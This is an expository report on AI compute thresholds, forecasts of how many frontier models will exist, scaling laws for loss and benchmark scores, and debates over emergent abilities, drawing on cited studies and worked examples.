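The best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so o4-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 equals about eight months of progress. o1-mini leads GPT-4.5 only slightly, but it came out five months earlier. A single score doesn't measure everything a model does, and GPT-4.5 may well have been better at tasks that depend on broad knowledge. Still, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 and probably miss three models that easily beat it.

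OpenAI's flagship models also got smaller for a while. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

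Distillation is another way to get a capable model with little compute. According to Ho's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Because distillation needs an existing model to learn from, it does little to help a developer go beyond the best models, but it is very useful for matching them. A distilled model can be far below a size threshold even if the model it learned from was far above it, so the threshold can miss a capable model.

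A developer can also leave the model as it is and use more compute at inference, for example by letting it reason for longer. This is quickly getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year, of which about 3× comes from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI gives a much wider range, 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) quotes a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold: using extra inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that has already been trained. It also points out that existing compute thresholds in law leave out inference.

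### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

Kumar and Manning begin with the world's total compute for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. This figure combines one estimate of 3.4× with another of 6.3×, using weights they admit are subjective. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90%, those in the next factor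 of ten about 9%, and so on. A program then draws models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out. They repeat this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

Epoch AI's projection of May 2025 works from the largest run instead. It multiplies expected spending on hardware by computing power per dollar and the length of the run, then spreads the other models out below the largest in the proportions seen since 2010. It is noticeably higher for 10²⁶ FLOP:

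| End of year | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, and from about 60 to over 500 by 2030. Training in the central scenario already requires around 50 gigawatts in 2030, about half the power Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion of hardware for the largest run that year, but cut this to $200 billion because the power demand looked unreasonable.

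Actual counts fit the forecasts so far, but they are not a demanding test. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be, though only nine of the 33 estimates have the list's highest grade of precision. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 is 45, in the middle of the range from 33 to 55. For the end of 2024, their method gives 23 models and Epoch AI had found 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. They also ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% intervals. However, they had built the method using data from those same years, which a proper backtest would have withheld.

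Both forecasts probably undercount large models. They rely on Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which must be highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at something. Of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, only 156 were notable. As models at 10²⁵ FLOP become ordinary, each new one will be less likely to qualify. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will be above 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the lower threshold, by the end of 2028.

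### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could, for instance, identify the largest run every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. In their forecast, the median number of new models covered stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Raising the cut-off to about a third of the largest run's compute lowers the median to between 6 and 8.

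With Grok 4 as the largest model, the one-tenth threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 would be above it, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o would not. This result depends heavily on Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of Grok 4's compute. If xAI used half as much, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B would also be covered.

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it worsens the problem of capable small models falling below the threshold. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold should depend on whether a model's risks come from its absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability has to fall as efficiency improves. Eventually such a model might need so little compute that nobody could monitor the hardware.

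The two aims diverge quickly. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a relative threshold rises 125-fold in three years. If efficiency improves by 2.5× a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixteenfold over the same period. The relative threshold would then be roughly 2,000 times too high to cover a new model that only just matched the abilities of models at the original threshold.

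## Scaling experiments: predicting loss and test scores

Compute thresholds make sense only if a model's training compute is a reasonable guide to its abilities. Developers can test this better than anyone else, because they can train a series of small models in the same way, see how performance changes with size, and extend the trend to a larger model they haven't trained yet. These forecasts are very accurate for the loss but less reliable for test scores, and most of the successful test-score forecasts are for models only slightly larger than those already trained.

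### A ladder of small models

Researchers call such a series a ladder. Each model has more parameters and is trained on more text than the one before, but all the models share the same network design, mixture of training text, and rules for choosing technical settings. The researchers fit a curve to the small models' results and extend it to the large model's size to forecast that model's results. If they later train the large model, they can check the forecast.

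Delphi, from an open research project called Marin, is one of the few ladders open to outsiders. Its models were trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, so the largest took about a third as much compute as GPT-3. Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 1/300 as much compute as the run it predicted.

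Even when the recipe stays the same, some settings need to change as models grow. For example, the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and its best value depends on the size of the model and the length of training. *Scaling with Collapse* reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes line up after a simple rescaling, but only if the developer has tuned such settings well for the amount of training data. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than it should, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. Even a small change in slope can cause a large error in the forecast for a much larger model.

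### The formula for the loss

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose experiments led to Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before, and L is the predicted loss. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from the ladder:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Several different words can follow almost any passage, so no model can bring the loss down to zero.
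- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. A sets how big this term is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, and B and β work in the same way.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these, doubling the parameters removes 21% of the second term, and doubling the text removes 18% of the third. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the prediction is

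L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

The same sum for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the third term, so more text would have helped it more than more parameters. The last digit of such predictions is unreliable because β is rounded to 0.28. Its unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.275 to 0.285, and across that range Chinchilla's third term falls from 0.188 to 0.142.

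The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget. For a given budget C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, a developer should increase parameters and text at the same rate.

### Why early scaling laws disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters, N, grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore use more than five times the parameters but less than twice the text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the exponents for parameters and text are both about 0.5, so the same developer would use roughly 3.2 times as much of each. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which fits the older advice.

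Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule and treated losses from partway through it as the results of shorter runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Later work points mostly to other causes. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token table, which makes up a large share of a tiny model. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then closed the gap with three corrections. They counted the compute of the network's last layer, shortened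 a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and tuned the optimiser separately for each size. The decline in the learning rate made little difference. All of these problems are worst for the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the trend.

Hoffmann's formula was also flawed. For Gopher's budget, it gave a best model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the team's two other methods gave more than 60 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from one of the published graphs and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They also pointed out that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors then traced the error to the fitting program, which had stopped too early. With the new constants,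 the best model for Gopher's budget has about 73 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's size.

| Model and constants | E | Parameter term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, original | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, refit | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

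The two sets of constants give losses for Chinchilla that differ by 2%. That difference is bigger than it looks, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute can remove. With the refitted constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice its training compute. Marin's error of 0.2% is small by this standard.

Changing the formula's shape can also improve its predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalysed Hoffmann's runs, fitting curves to the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters and using them to predict the loss of the larger ones. A power law of Hoffmann's kind was off by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.79%. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise report that their formula, Farseer, fits measured losses significantly better than Hoffmann's.

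### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts made before the results were available are OpenAI's for GPT-4, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a simple curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the biggest of these models took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4's actual loss was almost exactly on the curve in OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI published neither the compute figures nor a numerical error.

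OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = a / C^k

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in the published graph. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

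These results are strong because OpenAI registered the coding forecast before training finished. But the method worked only on problems that the small models sometimes solved, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly.

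### From loss to score in two stages

People rarely care about the loss for its own sake. The usual way to forecast a score on a benchmark has two stages. The first predicts the large model's loss from its compute, and the second converts that loss into a score, typically with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most the score can rise above b, L₀ is the loss at which the score has risen by half of a, and k sets how steeply it rises.

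Researchers often measure this loss on the benchmark's correct answers, where it can improve for a long time before the score does. Marin found that below about 10²¹ FLOP, its models scored near chance on benchmarks, though the probabilities they assigned to the correct answers rose steadily. Marin could not determine from its own small models how loss translates into a score, so it fitted the second stage to models from other developers.

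Meta forecast the test scores of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, in two stages. It trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each, while the final run used nearly 4,000 times that amount, though the second stage also drew on older Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, was only slightly too low.

The method works only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that they do, even when the network design or the vocabulary changes, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. That condition is demanding because improving the data is one of the main ways developers improve their models. The paper also warns that test-score forecasts have all the tuning problems of loss forecasts, plus new ones from later training stages and from the tests.

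### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. They work at Apple, and their law for a model's score Q, the fraction of answers it gets right, is

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, −log Q shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1 along an S-shaped path. The formula is nearly the same as OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding results, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of many pass rates and Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of one average score. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero:

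Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

The researchers ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The twelve benchmarks cover school science, common sense, factual questions, predicting the last word of a passage, mathematics and programming. For the main test, the researchers used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the scaling law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

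ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, shows how the law works. From Krajewski and colleagues' table of fitted values, α is about 0.184 and A about 4,890. (The table appears to list e^−α and ln A under the headings for A and α.) Guessing earns 29.2%. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

−ln Q′ = 4,890 / (6 × 10²¹)^0.184 ≈ 0.48, so Q′ ≈ 0.62

Q = 0.292 + 0.708 × 0.62 ≈ 0.73.

At 4 × 10²² FLOP, −ln Q′ falls to 0.34, which gives a score of 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q′ by about 0.65. These constants come from fitting the curve to all the models, including the largest, so the example illustrates the curve but is not a forecast.

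The real forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across the twelve benchmarks. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, another set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with six fitted constants had an average error of 2.5 points, though it did better on half of the benchmarks.

An average error of 2 points is small partly because the scores did not have far to move. On the fitted curves, ARC-Easy rises about 7 points over the whole extrapolation and GSM8K about 24. The average errors, 1.9 points on ARC-Easy and 5.6 on GSM8K, are both around a quarter of the rise. A forecast of no change on ARC-Easy would never have been off by much more than 7 points.

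Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-stage method on their own models. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used in the second stage, compared with 1.5 for the direct law (probably over a smaller set of benchmarks than the main test). They attribute this to errors in the first stage growing in the second. However, the two-stage curves also fitted the small models slightly less well on average, so the shape of the curves may be partly responsible. The comparison covers only one ladder and was made by the inventors of the direct law, and Meta's result shows that two stages can work over much longer extrapolations.

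Under the law, a model with enough compute would get everything right, which is unrealistic for benchmarks with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Adding a ceiling to the formula cut the error on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 3.0 points to 0.8. On two other benchmarks, the fitted ceilings were 78% and 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct, because none of the small models had scored anywhere near 100%.

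### Why many test scores are hard to predict

A larger model can get a multiple-choice question wrong that a smaller model gets right, even if the larger model gives the correct option a higher probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in five families of models on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gets a question right by giving the correct option 30% and three wrong options 25%, 25% and 20%. A larger model might give the correct option 40% but one wrong option 45%, and so get the question wrong.

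To forecast the score, a researcher therefore has to know how much probability goes to the right option and how the rest shifts among the specific wrong ones. The loss doesn't measure that shift. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its final score and found that each step weakened the relationship with scale. They suggest researchers might be able to fit scaling laws for the wrong options too.

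In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the broadest evidence that test scores are hard to forecast. They took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study, applied a simple transformation to the loss, and checked whether scores then improved in a smooth, nearly straight line. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

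Seemingly harmless changes also mattered. For example, the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, even though the models and their scores were the same. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, where the questions had fewer answer options and other details differed.

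### Whether the results conflict

Krajewski and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the view that test scores are unpredictable, citing Lourie and colleagues as an example. But the two teams measured different things. Krajewski and colleagues measured how far a forecast was from the true score, while Lourie and colleagues tested whether the relationship between loss and score followed a straight line. A forecast can be close even when the relationship isn't a straight line, particularly over a short distance.

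The two studies also used different tasks. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and, when fitting their law, left out any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues used 46 tasks, including many on which scores changed less predictably with scale, and kept those on which the models showed no progress. Scores are much easier to forecast once they are clearly above guessing.

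The rest of the difference probably comes from the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully tuned recipe. When they switched the training text to C4, which is web text without the added code and mathematics, the same formula still worked on eight benchmarks, but with different coefficients. On code and mathematics, the models did no better than guessing.

The results are therefore compatible. A developer with a stable recipe can make a useful forecast at a few times the scale of the largest small model, for a benchmark where the small models have already made progress. Lourie and colleagues give good reason to doubt that such a forecast would work for a benchmark picked at random. A fairer test of the direct law would apply it to all 46 tasks.

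### Newer methods

Three methods from 2026 try to get more information out of small or half-trained models than a loss and a score can provide.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu, which they trained on the histories of 144 training runs with 66 tasks each. It predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Given the first 20% of training on new runs, its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss, which no forecaster would have. NeuNeu also produces prediction intervals, which Krajewski and colleagues do not provide, and its 80% intervals contained the true score 78% of the time.

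Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast test scores from how well a model predicts each next token in expert solutions to problems. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the tokens of a solution fairly well. The researchers used early checkpoints (saved copies) of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its scores after about 18 times as much training. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The gains varied by benchmark, and on OpenBookQA the new forecast was off by 7 points while the compute forecast was almost exactly right.

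Both of these results predict the later part of a training run from its beginning, rather than predicting a large model's performance from small models. This can help a developer stop a bad run early, but only after someone has started training the model. Patel and colleagues say they do not know whether their curves hold across models of different sizes.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, do forecast larger models, and they tackle the case in which small models score close to zero. They give the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and vary the amount of help, H. Even weak models then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with H. More help turns out to work much like more compute, so one formula can cover both:

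score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

The full version also has a fitted floor and ceiling. The researchers fit it to small models given many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

They tested this on Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K. Models below 10²² FLOP scored only 0.5% to 2% without hints. For the most successful kind of hint, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. Fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the method predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary fit, without hints, was 13 points too low with the same models and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, an ordinary fit to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. A forecast using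 simpler hints missed by 3 points.

van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts after the large models existed, so they are backtests, unlike Marin's forecast of the loss. Their accuracy also depended on repetition. Several runs at most sizes, with different random starting points, gave an average error of 3.3 points on Delphi, while a single run at each size gave 10.2.

| Forecast | Distance | What it predicted | Error |
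|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 300× | Loss | 0.2% |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | Up to 6.7× | 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two stages | Up to 6.7× | Benchmarks from the same study | 4.4 to 4.7 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | 1,000× | GSM8K | Under 3 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, no hints | 1,000× | GSM8K | 13 points |
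| Patel and colleagues | 18×, within one run | 10 benchmarks | 2.4 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 5×, within one run | 66 tasks | 2.0 points on average |

### Changed recipes, agents and long jumps

A ladder's forecasts apply only to models trained with the same recipe. Krajewski and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, other optimisers or models that process images, and they warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe. This limits how useful a forecast is to anyone outside the company, because rivals may have better methods and the developer may change its own before the large run begins. Outsiders rarely have a ladder, so they usually compare models from different developers, which mixes differences in recipe with differences in compute.

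Most of these experiments also stop at the end of pretraining. Post-training has its own settings, which would need their own ladder. Some early evidence suggests that forecasts can extend further. Patel and colleagues followed their measures through one model's post-training, up to nearly twice the amount of training used in their fit. The hinted forecasts included four families of finished models, though van Adrichem and colleagues caution that only Delphi was built as a ladder with a single data recipe.

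There is even less evidence for agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. All the tests described here ask for a single answer or a short program. Hints could work for agents, for example by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried this. It would also be expensive, because a ladder needs many repeated measurements. The researchers calculate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model.

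The remaining problem is how far a forecast must reach beyond the models it is based on. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, then 6.7 times the compute is about 14 months of growth, and 100 times is almost three years. Forecasts of the loss have held up over such distances, as have a few forecasts of scores from OpenAI, Meta, and van Adrichem and colleagues. But each of those score forecasts concerns one large model and one or two benchmarks, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. Results from small models also can't rule out a change that begins only at a larger scale. Researchers dispute whether abilities really appear suddenly, but either way, a score that stays near zero on every small model provides almost no information for an ordinary fit. Over three years, a developer would also almost certainly change its training recipe,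 so even a correct extrapolation would describe a model that nobody was going to build.

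## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

If every model tested so far scores zero on a task, or no better than guessing, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. Around 2022, researchers began collecting cases in which a series of models showed no progress on a task until a larger one did well.

### The early examples

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a developer could predict a larger model's loss quite precisely without knowing what the model would be able to do. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The paper compares predicting loss and predicting specific abilities to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are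 easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and any one task is a tiny part of it.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. One of its examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the problem was its design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested trying a model that reads in both. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, did better than guessing once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

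The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, scores rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and at 10²³ for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues stress that better training data could lower the scale needed. They also found techniques that help only large models. One is asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, which began to beat ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOP.

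"Emergence" can also mean that models have abilities nobody trained them for, or that they form internal models of the world. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes both claims from sudden improvement, the claim that matters most for forecasting.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued for a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which is that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule.

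Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from about 11% to 60%.

| Chance that each token is right | Five-token answer fully right | Ten-token answer fully right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten |
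|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 12% | 1% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily while the ten-token score stays near zero and then shoots up. The argument also connects to scaling laws. The loss on a correct token is −ln p, so the score for an answer of length L is roughly

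score ≈ e^(−L × loss per token).

If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, accuracy on tasks with long answers rises late and steeply. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, but it gives curves of the right shape.

Too few test questions can make the rise look even sharper. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. Comparing too few models has a similar effect. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement in that range looks like one step.

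Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the right option has the highest probability. That percentage would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. But the researchers also rescored LaMDA on several tasks where it had seemed to jump, using the probability it gave to the right option, and the jumps disappeared.

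"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment designed to produce a sudden jump. In small networks trained to reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. But when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

### Where the scoring explanation falls short

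Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were mirages, and wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. Some jumps still appear under a smoother measure. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

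The strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, is also often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. If a model's share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%, its users have gained something new, even if the underlying probabilities changed gradually.

A smooth measure is useful to a forecaster only if it can be converted back into the score. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. The conversion is fairly easy for addition and much harder for multiple-choice questions, where it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

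### Smooth averages made of many jumps

Sudden abilities and a smooth loss can both be real. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numerical sequence, and a model either has it or doesn't. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

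p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on text that needs the others. Adding up their shares gives an extra loss proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and therefore

L(N) − E ∝ 1 / N^α.

This has the same form as the parameter term in Hoffmann's formula. The smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

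The model also explains why rare skills are learned late. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of text needed to learn the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum needs about 630 times as much text as the first.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed the power law for α = 0.4. In each, a small network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. For a given subtask, networks below some size typically failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss over all subtasks fell along a power law.

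The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the publicly released Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several quanta, but this makes the theory hard to refute because it fits both sudden and gradual improvement. They concede that a simple smooth process might be a better explanation. A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), also uses quanta but proposes that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

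If the original model is right, a researcher could forecast an ability by estimating how often predicting the training text requires it. The researcher would need to know which quanta the ability depends on, and complex abilities probably depend on many.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text requires several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text. They also assume that mistakes on these questions track the part of the loss that training can remove, which roughly halves when parameters and training text both grow tenfold. From these assumptions, they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

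A list of 10,000 skills contains about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four. Even a tenth of these sets would outnumber Qwen3-1.7B's training tokens, so a model that could handle that many must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data. Many complex abilities could therefore appear over a fairly narrow range of scale. Arora and Goyal nevertheless prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

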